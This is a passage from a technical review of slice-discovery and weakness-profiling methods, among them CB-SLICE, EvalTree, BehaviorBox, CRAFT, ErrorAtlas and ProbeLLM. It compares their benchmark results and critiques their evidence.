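| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had the highest score on three datasets and tied with GEORGE on MetaShift. Its lead over Domino on Waterbirds was 0.06, less than the 0.07 variation in its results between runs. On networks that learned concepts and labels together, CB-SLICE had the highest score on all four datasets, with scores between 0.83 and 1.00.

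Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole group belonged to the known slice. On Waterbirds, the share was 70% for CB-SLICE and 17% for Domino. Much of that difference is expected, because CB-SLICE's groups contain only errors, while Domino's also contain correct predictions.

CB-SLICE had other advantages. Its concept lists included the attributes that define the known slices, such as the Waterbirds backgrounds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. Of the other methods, only HiBug2 received the same concept labels. CB-SLICE also returned 16 groups on CelebA, while Domino returned only 2, so CB-SLICE had more chances to match a known slice. Domino might have done better with its usual 25 groups.

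The target on CelebA is also unclear. The paper describes the second known slice as women with heavy makeup, but its table of accuracies marks women without lipstick as the error slice. The lipstick description fits the results better, because the network in the table above was right on 68.4% of women without lipstick and 98.3% of those with it.

### The women described as "native" and "man"

Konforti and colleagues give an example of how descriptions from outside the network can go wrong. For a group of women whom the network had classified as men, Bias-to-Text gave the word "native" as an explanation of the errors, and Domino gave "man". "Native" doesn't help explain the errors and may reflect a bias in the captioning model, while "man" is wrong because the pictures show women.

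The word "man" may come from the way the phrases were matched to the groups. The researchers used Domino to describe the groups that CB-SLICE had found, with phrases built from the concept list. Each phrase had a male and a female version, such as "a photo of a male with blonde hair". If these women have features that both CLIP and the classifier associate with men, a male phrase can match the group best. The description would then reflect the classifier's mistake without explaining it. A developer who took it literally might add more pictures of men to the training set, which could make the errors more frequent.

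The example raises a reasonable concern, but the researchers chose it to illustrate their argument. They did not count how often the words from Bias-to-Text or Domino were wrong, nor did they have people rate the three methods' descriptions. In Kim and colleagues' hair-colour test, "man" was the right answer, so the same keyword can be right for one classifier and wrong for another trained on the same portraits.

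### Most landbirds on water are classified correctly

Konforti and colleagues found that their networks classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, although Waterbirds is usually described as a dataset where classifiers fail on both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The full figures below are for the network that learned concepts and labels together, with the numbers of errors calculated from the accuracies. The researchers mixed the validation pictures in the same proportions as the training set.

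| Group | Pictures | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,722 | 99.7% | about 8 |
| Landbirds on water | 155 | 80.6% | about 30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 44 | 63.6% | about 16 |
| Waterbirds on water | 775 | 94.7% | about 41 |

"Landbirds on water", the best-known description in this field, is a real error slice. The network gets 19% of these pictures wrong, compared with 0.3% of landbirds on land. But the description covers about 125 successes and 30 failures, and accuracy on these pictures is 17 percentage points below the overall accuracy of about 97%. It would therefore have narrowly missed the 20-point threshold that Johnson and colleagues used in their user study, and counted as incorrect.

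It is even less useful for deciding when to trust the network, because a user who sees a bird on water and the answer "waterbird" doesn't know whether the bird is a landbird. In this validation set, about 764 pictures fit that pattern, and the answer is right for about 96% of them.

The two known slices also contain only about 46 of the 95 errors, and about 44% of the errors made by the network that learned the concepts first. The group with the most errors is waterbirds on water, where the background should help. A method can score 100% on Waterbirds without describing any of those errors.

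Kim and colleagues tested a different network, but their results agree with the 80% figure. The network correctly classified 75.0% of the landbird pictures that matched "water", 80.0% of those that matched "lake", and 44.4% of those that matched "ocean". The lower accuracy for "ocean" suggests that some water backgrounds may cause more errors than others, a difference that isn't visible in the standard two-way split into land and water.

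CB-SLICE finds that many of the failures involve size. In one group of landbirds by lakes, the network had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and all of the medium-sized birds by lakes are. Medium size and a lake together therefore strongly indicate "waterbird", although the lake alone usually does not lead to an error. This description is more specific than "landbirds on water" and suggests a different repair, such as adding images of medium-sized landbirds by lakes to the training data.

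The network may have predicted "medium size" because of the lake, since most medium-sized birds in its training pictures were on water. The background would then still be the underlying cause of the error, and CB-SLICE would have found only an intermediate step. Waterbirds pictures are composites, so researchers could easily test this by pasting the same bird onto a forest background and seeing whether the predicted size changes.

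The other doubt is about accuracy. CB-SLICE examines only errors, so every group it returns has an accuracy of 0%. The network may also have predicted "medium size" for many landbirds by lakes that it then classified correctly. Konforti and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on all the pictures that match the keywords, so we don't know whether their description would pass the test that "landbirds on water" narrowly fails.

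### Auditing a different model

Most image classifiers in use are not concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary network would have to train a bottleneck model on the same data and audit that one. Konforti and colleagues point out that other researchers also use dedicated models to analyse a dataset. But the two kinds of network can have very different weaknesses, as their own accuracy figures show:

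| Slice | Ordinary network | Concepts first, then labels | Concepts and labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Women without lipstick | 95.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

The bottleneck models did worse on all of these slices. On CelebA, their severe weaknesses were only mild in the ordinary network. A developer who audited the bottleneck model would have concluded that blond men were a concern, although the ordinary network classified more than 95% of them correctly. CB-SLICE can describe the bottleneck model's errors well but still give an inaccurate picture of errors in the network that the developer plans to use.

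*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) explains that even a bottleneck model can bypass its concepts, in which case correcting or corrupting them has less effect on the label. For instance, if the predicted concept probabilities pass through the bottleneck, small differences between them can carry hidden information about the label. Konforti and colleagues reduce this risk by passing on only whether each concept is "present" or "absent". A concept's meaning may still not match its name, as the possible link between lakes and "medium size" illustrates.

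The concept list limits what CB-SLICE can find, as the attribute list limits HiBug2. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that results may get worse when the list is incomplete or the labels are noisy. Experts had not corrected either problem on MetaShift, where the concept labels came from CLIP. CB-SLICE also relies on an outside model for its vocabulary on that dataset, although the bottleneck still connects the concepts to the label.

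### New slices

The scores count only known slices, but CB-SLICE also returned groups that matched none of them. Konforti and colleagues judged these from example pictures and keywords. The keywords make the mistakes in two MNIST-Sum groups easy to understand. In one group, the network misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum of 3 and 3 as 5. In the other, it misread the 2 in (0,2) as a 0 and gave the sum as 0.

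The paper's accuracy table allows a rough check of these two discoveries. The network that learned concepts and labels together was right on 96.7% of all digit pairs, 95.2% of (3,3) pairs and 97.2% of (0,2) pairs. So (3,3) is at most a mild weakness, and the network does slightly better on (0,2) than overall. It got about seven of the 250 (0,2) pairs wrong. These errors may share a cause, perhaps that those 2s look like 0s, but "(0,2) pairs" is not an error slice, and neither was "zebras with people".

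## EvalTree: describing the weaknesses of language models

While an image classifier's errors usually depend on what the picture shows, a language model's errors depend more on what a question asks it to do. Two math questions may both mention a triangle, though one needs trigonometry and the other only arithmetic. Methods for language models therefore often group benchmark questions by the capability they test. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the result a weakness profile, a list of descriptions of the capabilities on which a model scores badly. A typical entry is "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 49.1% of such questions right, compared with 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements.

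### Building the tree

EvalTree organises a benchmark in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the skill required, leaving out the details of the question.
2. EvalTree computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. K-means divides the phrases into clusters, then divides each cluster again, and so on. At every step EvalTree tries between 2 and 10 clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own cluster and far from the next one. It stops dividing a cluster when no split has a positive score.
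4. GPT-4o mini summarises the phrases in each of the smallest clusters, then summarises those summaries, and continues to the top of the tree.

Each point in the tree, or node, has a description and a set of questions. EvalTree uses the tested model's answers only after it has built the tree, so a developer can use one tree for many models. This order also means that a node can't look like a weakness merely because the method grouped errors together, as happened with "zebras with people".

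Descriptions high in the tree can be vague because they have to cover everything below them. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) ran EvalTree on five small models in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. The first weakness it returned for Gemma 2 2B begins "Analyzing and applying mathematical functions and data to optimize relationships", which could describe much of the benchmark. *COMPREHEND* (2026), a later method for building such trees, reports that longer and more specific descriptions made a model's scores easier to predict.

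### Choosing the weak nodes

The user sets an accuracy threshold τ. For a node with *n* questions, of which the model got *k* right, EvalTree calculates the chance of a result at least this bad if the true accuracy were τ:

p = Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) · τⁱ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. The node passes this binomial test if p is below 5%. EvalTree reports a node if it passes and all its direct children with at least 20 questions pass too. Otherwise it looks further down. Here is an invented example with τ at 50%:

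| Node | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | p | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (parent) | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.01 | yes |
| Areas and volumes | 45 | 24 | 53% | 0.72 | no |
| Trigonometric relationships | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.001 | yes |
| Coordinates | 15 | 4 | 27% | 0.06 | no |

EvalTree does not report "geometry", because the model does well enough on areas and volumes. It reports "trigonometric relationships", provided that any large children of that node also pass the test. "Coordinates" is too small to block its parent. It fails the test itself, but would have passed with one fewer correct answer. The smallest node EvalTree can report has five questions. With τ at 50%, getting all five wrong is enough, since this would happen by chance only 3% of the time.

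The 5% limit applies to each node separately. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for multiple tests, a problem that also affected HiBug2, and they leave any adjustment to the choice of the threshold τ. That choice matters a great deal, since Bohacek and colleagues obtained 71 profiles for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by varying it.

### Accuracy on held-out questions

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions the tested model got wrong and 50 it got right, and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval has a language model list the capabilities in a benchmark, reduces the list to 20, and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then keep the capabilities on which the tested model scored lowest.

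For the MATH test, the researchers used 4,000 questions to find weaknesses and another 1,000 to check them. GPT-4o mini decided which of the 1,000 matched each description, and the researchers measured accuracy on all the matches. Llama 3.1 8B got 48.7% of the test questions right overall. These are five of the ten weaknesses in one of its EvalTree profiles, with the descriptions shortened:

| Description | Accuracy on matching questions | Performance gap |
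|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations and their complex roots | 16.7% | 32 points |
| Recursive relationships and sequences | 25.0% | 24 points |
| Spatial relationships and dimensions | 35.1% | 14 points |
| Geometric properties and transformations | 37.7% | 11 points |
| Numbers in various numeral systems | 46.5% | 2 points |

The first two gaps would pass the 20-point threshold from the user study by Johnson and colleagues, while the last is barely a weakness. The lowest accuracy, 16.7%, may come from very few questions, since one right answer out of six would give that result.

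The model's average accuracy was 35.4% on the ten weaknesses in the corresponding TextDiff profile and 38.5% on QualEval's, so both methods also found questions that were harder than usual. Accuracy varied widely within TextDiff's list. The model got 11.1% right on trigonometric equations and identities but 60.0% on matrices and determinants, which is better than its overall score.

Across profiles of different sizes, EvalTree had the lowest average accuracy of the three methods. However, the researchers plotted the best result that any threshold gave on the test questions, which a developer could not know in advance. This favours methods that can produce more profiles, and may account for some of EvalTree's lead. EvalTree can produce dozens of profiles, whereas TextDiff and QualEval can produce at most 20 each because they only shorten a list of 20.

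### Ten planted weaknesses

To test whether the methods miss anything, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and simulated a model that had them. The simulated model answers a question correctly with probability

*p* × *d*ᵐ

where *m* is the number of planted weaknesses that the question tests. With *p* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.2, the model is right on 70% of ordinary questions, 14% of those that test one planted weakness, and 2.8% of those that test two.

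Precision here is the share of questions matching a returned description that also match a planted weakness, averaged over the descriptions. Recall is the share of questions matching a planted weakness that also match a returned description, averaged over the planted weaknesses. F1 combines the two. With ten descriptions per method, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
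| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval covers almost everything because its descriptions are broad. One of them, "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", fits nearly any mathematics question. EvalTree misses more, but its descriptions are much more specific. One planted weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree's description named the formulas, while TextDiff's mentioned only polynomials and their roots.

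Like Domino's planted slices, all ten weaknesses have short names, so the test provides little evidence about failures that span several skills, such as losing track of a condition halfway through a long solution.

### Which questions match a description

Both tests rely on GPT-4o mini to label, yes or no, whether the key aspects of a question's correct solution require the skill in a given description. Zeng and colleagues do not report comparing these labels with mathematicians' answers. In the planted test, GPT-4o mini's labels also determine which questions the planted weaknesses affect. If it consistently misinterprets a phrase, the same error affects both sides of the comparison and may not lower the score.

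Even a fairly accurate judge can hide a weakness in a rare skill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions test the skill, and the tested model answers 10 of those and 475 of the other 950 correctly. Its accuracy is 20% on the skill and 48.5% overall, a gap of 28.5 points. If the judge correctly labels 45 of the 50 as testing the skill but also mislabels 95 of the others, a false-alarm rate of 10%, the model would be right on about 57 of these 140 questions, or 40%. The measured gap would shrink to about 8 points.

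The judge could also make a weakness look larger than it is. Difficult problems tend to have long solutions that use many skills, so the judge may answer "yes" to them more often. The matching questions would then be harder than average for reasons unrelated to the description. Comparing them with other questions of similar difficulty would help separate this effect from a real weakness.

SemSlicer's slices were imperfect even for simple attributes such as "Muslim", and whether a solution requires "geometric reasoning" is less clear-cut. In *COMPREHEND*, the correlation between a language model's scores and the average of several human raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. *COMPREHEND* used ratings rather than yes/no answers, so this is only indirect evidence about EvalTree, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of the matches.

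### Asking a person instead

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person decide which texts belong in a slice and try to keep the number of decisions small. They train a simple classifier on the person's answers, using Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of each text as input. They then have the person judge the texts whose classifications are least certain, update the classifier with the new answers, and repeat the process.

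The experiment used a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. On several slices, the classifier needed 2% to 10% of the available slice labels to become about as accurate as with all of them. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed a few hundred labels. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad" and "disagree", were harder, probably because their comments have fewer words in common. The best accuracy for "disagree" was 85.8%, with 250 of the 12,504 labels.

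That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 20% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The researchers chose the slices from existing labels, so the experiment tests how easily a person can mark out a slice they already have in mind, but not whether the method would help them find an unknown one or whether a toxicity model does badly on the slices.

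### Other benchmarks and newer models

Zeng and colleagues also checked whether weak nodes remain weak on questions from other datasets. They placed each new question in an existing tree by embedding its skill phrase and moving to the nearest cluster at every level. They used a tree built from MATH to sort CollegeMath, another mathematics benchmark, and a tree built from 10,000 chatbot conversations to sort two other collections of conversations. In general, the lower they set the threshold for a weak node, the worse the models did on the new questions placed in those nodes.

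This is good evidence that the groups reflect something lasting about the models. It is weaker evidence about the descriptions, because questions were assigned to groups using embeddings. A developer who has only the descriptions might pick out different questions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, repeated the comparison on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used half of each benchmark to find weak groups and the other half to test them. In their own method, TIDE, a language model proposes several rules for sorting the questions, such as by the number of reasoning steps, and sorts them under each rule. TIDE mainly favours rules that separate questions the models answer well from those they answer badly, or that bring out differences between models. The table shows how far accuracy on the weak groups fell below the overall score, averaged over the five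 models:

| Method | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | DROP (reading) | BBQ (social bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 1.1 points | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| QualEval | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| EvalTree | 6.5 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| TIDE | 5.2 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |

EvalTree found substantial weaknesses on reasoning puzzles and almost none on reading or social bias. Dividing questions by skill may be wrong for the reading and social bias benchmarks, since questions that need the same skill can differ in other ways that affect the model's performance. TIDE, which can divide questions by any property, found larger weaknesses than EvalTree did on three of the four benchmarks.

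Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that EvalTree's weak groups on MMLU-Pro are artefacts of the questions used to find them, because the order of the groups, from worst to least bad, often changed on the held-out questions. But they treated the order in which EvalTree returned the groups as a ranking, and EvalTree does not sort them by severity. The positive drops on MMLU-Pro are better evidence, and they suggest that the weaknesses were real but mostly modest.

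### A weakness that lay in the voting

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models at each node of a tree built from these requests. At one node, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked surprisingly low, below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. The node's description begins "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", so a reader might conclude that GPT-4 was bad at handling sensitive subjects.

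Toxic requests may be another explanation, since an automatic filter flagged 19.5% of requests at the node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the site. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse such requests, and voters preferred models that complied. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters at this node chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% across the site. The 86.8% may come from a small sample, since 33 votes out of 38 would give the same percentage.

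GPT-4 did rank low at this node, but the cause was how the answers were scored, much as wrong test labels can create false error slices. Training GPT-4 to score better there would have made it more willing to produce toxic text. Only someone who read the requests and answers could have discovered this problem, because nothing in the description indicates it.

### BehaviorBox: where two models differ

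Votes and benchmark scores both require someone to judge an answer. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) avoid this in *BehaviorBox* by comparing how well two models predict existing text. They gave pairs of models about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every word.

BehaviorBox adds the two models' probabilities for a word to an embedding of that word in its context. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, then rewrites each resulting list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a set of 3,000. For each feature, BehaviorBox takes up to 50 words that show it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the words, and the researchers correct or discard descriptions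 that do not fit.

The resulting slices are much narrower than EvalTree's. One, for example, contains the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". The larger of two Llama 2 models was better at predicting dialect and old-fashioned spellings, while the smaller was better at predicting tabs in stories. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text worse overall than the version without chat training, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, including conversational phrases.

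To check BehaviorBox's findings, Tjuatja and Neubig let two 13-billion-parameter models, Llama and OLMo, write freely and compared 500 texts from each. If BehaviorBox had found that one model was better at predicting a string, such as "https" or a quotation mark, they expected that model to write it more often. Six of their eight predictions held. One of the other two concerned "morrow", as in "to-morrow", which appeared in none of the texts. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts per model, it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

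This confirms that the two models differ in how often they use certain strings, but most of the descriptions are more specific than that. The probabilities also strongly influence the features, so the words BehaviorBox selects may be the ones on which the models happen to differ most. Measuring both models on every "if you were" in a new collection of text would show whether the description holds generally.

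### Training on the weaknesses

A weakness profile can also guide the choice of training data. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 new questions and answers based on the nine weaknesses EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on them. Its accuracy on the MATH test questions rose from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain was 2.5 times the gain from questions based on a general description of mathematical reasoning. On DS-1000, a test of programming for data science, the same approach raised another model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%.

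EvalTree's data also worked better than data based on TextDiff's or QualEval's profiles, so using a list of skills does not explain the whole benefit. But EvalTree's descriptions are more specific, and specific instructions may produce more varied questions whether or not they concern a weakness. Training on data generated from equally specific descriptions of the model's strengths would test this. The researchers also measured accuracy on the whole benchmark, which doesn't show whether the model improved most on its weaknesses.

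In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a whole question is too large a unit of analysis. A model may get a mathematics problem wrong because it chose the wrong equation, made an arithmetic error or left out the units, and each mistake needs different training. CRAFT uses questions that come with a list of grading criteria, such as "the response cites the controlling statute". It writes a capability description for each criterion and clusters those descriptions into a tree. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and CRAFT selects the nodes with the lowest pass rates among those with more than 30 criteria.

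The researchers built their tree from 20,443 criteria for questions about finance and law. They then trained four small models on about 1,000 examples chosen by CRAFT, by EvalTree or without any targeting, and tested them on 13 other benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Model and field | No targeting | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
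| Gemma-3-4B, law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

CRAFT had the highest average in seven of the eight rows and led EvalTree by a mean of 2.4 points. EvalTree beat untargeted data in only five rows, and its average lead across all eight was 0.7 points. Its large advantage on MATH therefore did not carry over to this setting, where the test benchmarks differ more from the questions used to find the weaknesses.

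Some of CRAFT's smaller leads may be due to chance. The published margins of error come from running the same trained model several times, so they exclude variation between training runs. In a separate experiment on how to select nodes, CRAFT's average for Qwen3-4B on law was 50.4 instead of 53.0, a difference twice as large as its lead over EvalTree there. The leads of five or six points in finance are more convincing, but they are still indirect evidence that the descriptions are right, because Gupta and colleagues did not check whether the models failed unusually often on new criteria that matched the descriptions.

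## ErrorAtlas and ProbeLLM: sorting language-model errors into named types

A language model's failures can be described by slice or by error type. "Questions that need trigonometry" is a slice. A developer can check whether a question needs trigonometry before the model sees it, and can send such questions to a stronger model or a person. "Left out a required part of the answer" is an error type, which describes the answer, so nobody can tell whether it applies until the model has answered and someone has found the answer wrong.

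Error types can still guide repairs. If many wrong answers contain arithmetic mistakes, giving the model a calculator may help with questions on any subject. EvalTree's capability trees can't show a shared mistake like this directly, because they sort questions by the skill required rather than by what went wrong.

The two kinds of description also need different tests. A performance gap can't be used to test an error type, since every answer of that type is already a failure. The main test is whether different judges assign the same type to the same answer. To use a type as a warning, a developer would also have to find out which questions tend to produce it.

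### How ErrorMap builds ErrorAtlas

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, present a method for sorting errors, ErrorMap, and a ready-made set of error types, ErrorAtlas. ErrorMap uses a language model at every step:

1. The model reads a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each item. It then writes a short label for the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from that one.
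2. It reads the labels in batches and groups them into at most 25 categories, which it revises after each batch.
3. It assigns each label to one category. It can then divide each category in the same way, down to three levels.

To build ErrorAtlas, the researchers ran ErrorMap on failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, which cover exam questions, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for the analysis. The result has 17 main categories. These are the six most common:

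| Error type | What the answer does | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | omits something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | misunderstands the task | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | draws a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | mistakes one thing for another | 9.0% |
| Computation error | gets a calculation or derivation wrong | 8.5% |
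| Output formatting error | breaks a formatting rule | 7.7% |

Another list in the same paper ranks logical reasoning errors first, probably because it weights the datasets differently. Three difficult benchmarks alone account for 947 logical reasoning errors, or 13% of all the failures analysed, so the 9.1% in the table is probably an average in which each dataset counts equally. The most common error type therefore depends on which datasets the researchers include and how they weight them.

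The three benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, which developers often use to measure reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judge that about 44% of the errors on them were slips, such as miscounting or leaving something out, that had little to do with reasoning. That figure depends on what counts as reasoning, since their "computation error" type includes faulty derivations, which many people would call reasoning errors.

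One of their examples shows how hard it can be to choose a single type. A model had to find all triples of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders, but its final answer gave only one of them. ErrorMap labelled this "Incomplete solution set", and the researchers use it to illustrate missing elements. But the model had also stopped searching before it ruled out 9 as the largest number, so another reader could reasonably choose "incomplete reasoning", a separate type in ErrorAtlas.

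In another example, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so GPT-4o's response was counted as a failure for a missing element. Many people would have accepted the response, so some of the errors in the largest category may come from strict reference answers.

### Checks on the categories

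Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the failures. This is a weak result by itself, because broad enough categories can cover any failure.

A second language model checked the assignments by choosing between an error's assigned category and another picked at random. It preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. This test can hardly detect overlap between categories. If half of all failures fit two categories equally well and ErrorMap picked one arbitrarily, the random alternative would be the other suitable category in only 1 of 16 such cases, because there are 17 categories. A judge that guessed in those cases and was right in all others would still agree with ErrorMap about 98% of the time. Offering the second most plausible category would be a much better test.

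The second model also accepted 91% of ErrorMap's explanations of individual errors. But it saw each explanation before judging it, and accepting a plausible explanation is easier than producing one independently.

The researchers then reworded the analysis prompt and compared the new labels with the old ones. In 75 of the 100 examples they read themselves, the labels described the same problem in different words or at a different level of detail. In the other 25, the new label named a different error. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the diagnosis, although the researchers suggest that some of these errors may have more than one valid name.

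The list of categories was more stable. When the researchers rebuilt it with a reworded prompt and a larger sample, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and half the original sample, only 52% did. The researchers matched the lists by hand and were fairly generous, counting "syntax or code generation error" as a match for "computation error", for instance.

### ProbeLLM: searching for new failures

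ErrorAtlas sorts failures that existing benchmarks have exposed, while *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to find more. It starts with benchmark questions and has a language model, usually GPT-5.2, write further ones. This model can vary an earlier question or move to a subject that the search has not covered. It can also use web search and run Python code to establish the correct answer.

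The questions form a tree, in which each new question branches off from an earlier one. To decide where to branch next, ProbeLLM follows the highest-scoring questions down the tree:

score(*v*) = *E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + β × √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

*N*(*v*) is the number of new questions generated so far from question *v* or its branches, and *E*(*v*) is how many of those the tested model got wrong. Question *v* branched from question *u*. The first term favours places where the model often fails, the second favours places the search has barely explored, and β sets the balance between them.

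Suppose *N*(*u*) is 20 and β is 1. Question A has led to 15 new questions and 9 failures, so it scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05. Question B has led to only 3 new questions and 1 failure, so it scores 0.33 + 1.00 = 1.33. ProbeLLM chooses B, although A has the higher failure rate, because three questions are too few to rule out a serious weakness. With β at 0.3, it would choose A.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five starting benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. The search is designed to find difficult questions, so these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

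### Contrasting failures with nearby successes

For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the answer differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM embeds the question and this description together, so that failures with similar questions and similar mistakes end up close together. It then applies HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated items. For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN left out between 32% and 51% of the failures, so no cluster description covers them. This is more cautious than ErrorAtlas, which has 95.2% coverage.

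To describe a cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and several from the cluster's edge. It pairs each failure from the edge with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Suppose a model miscounts the days between 27 February and 3 March in 2024, but gets the same question right for 2023. Someone who saw only the failure might write "counting days between dates". The pair suggests the narrower description "counting days across 29 February".

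ProbeLLM improves on describing failures alone by also showing the language model some successes, much as AdaVision's users saw correct predictions. But it shows only the nearest success for each failure at the edge of a cluster, and none for the smallest clusters. The language model doesn't see how many other successes also fit its description.

Huang and colleagues report no test of whether the descriptions predict failures on new questions. Five people with a background in computer science rated the descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.3 for how well a description fitted the failures, 4.4 for how specific it was and 4.5 for how useful it seemed. They also spotted failures that the researchers had inserted from another cluster with 93% accuracy. These results show that the clusters are coherent, but in the user study by Johnson and colleagues, coherence barely predicted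 whether a description was correct.

ProbeLLM could run the missing test by writing 50 new questions that match a description and 50 on the same subject that don't, then comparing the failure rates. Someone would first have to reword each description as a statement about questions, because Huang and colleagues want descriptions to capture how a model fails, not just what the questions are about. For example, "forgets leap days" would become "questions about periods that include 29 February".

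Wrong reference answers can also cause correct answers to be counted as failures. The raters judged 93.6% of the references correct. If about 6 in 100 are wrong, and a model with a recorded failure rate of 36% answers those six questions correctly, then one in six of its recorded failures is false.

ProbeLLM found 16 clusters of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5 for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models have fewer kinds of failure, in more specialised subjects. One GPT-5.2 cluster, for example, concerned a detail of spectroscopy. But the error rate also fell from 75% to 29%, so with 400 questions per model, there were about 300 failures to cluster for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 116 for GPT-5.2. The smaller number of failures may explain most of the drop in clusters.

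### Error patterns as short programs

Both ErrorAtlas and ProbeLLM rely on a language model to interpret their descriptions. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) write each description as a small Python program, called a filter, so no language model has to interpret it. A filter flags known mistakes in the text a model has written so far. It can stop an error before the model finishes, but it can't predict one from the request alone.

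One task was to write programs in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. The tested model first writes 50 programs, and a compiler rejects the invalid ones and gives a reason for each. The method groups the rejected programs by reason, and GPT-5.4 mini writes filters for each group. The method keeps a filter only if it catches some errors and wrongly flags no more than 1% of valid programs. It then repeats the process twice with the filters in place, since blocking the most common errors can expose others.

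Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often used operations that don't exist in MLIR. A filter that looks for the names of three such operations triggered on 35% of the model's errors. The three most active filters for this model together caught 51.7% of its errors, about 70% of what all 20 filters caught (74.2%). The researchers evaluated the filters on 200 programs that they hadn't used to learn them.

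The result varies greatly between tasks and models, as these figures for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Task | Qwen: top three filters | Qwen: all filters | Llama: top three filters | Llama: all filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
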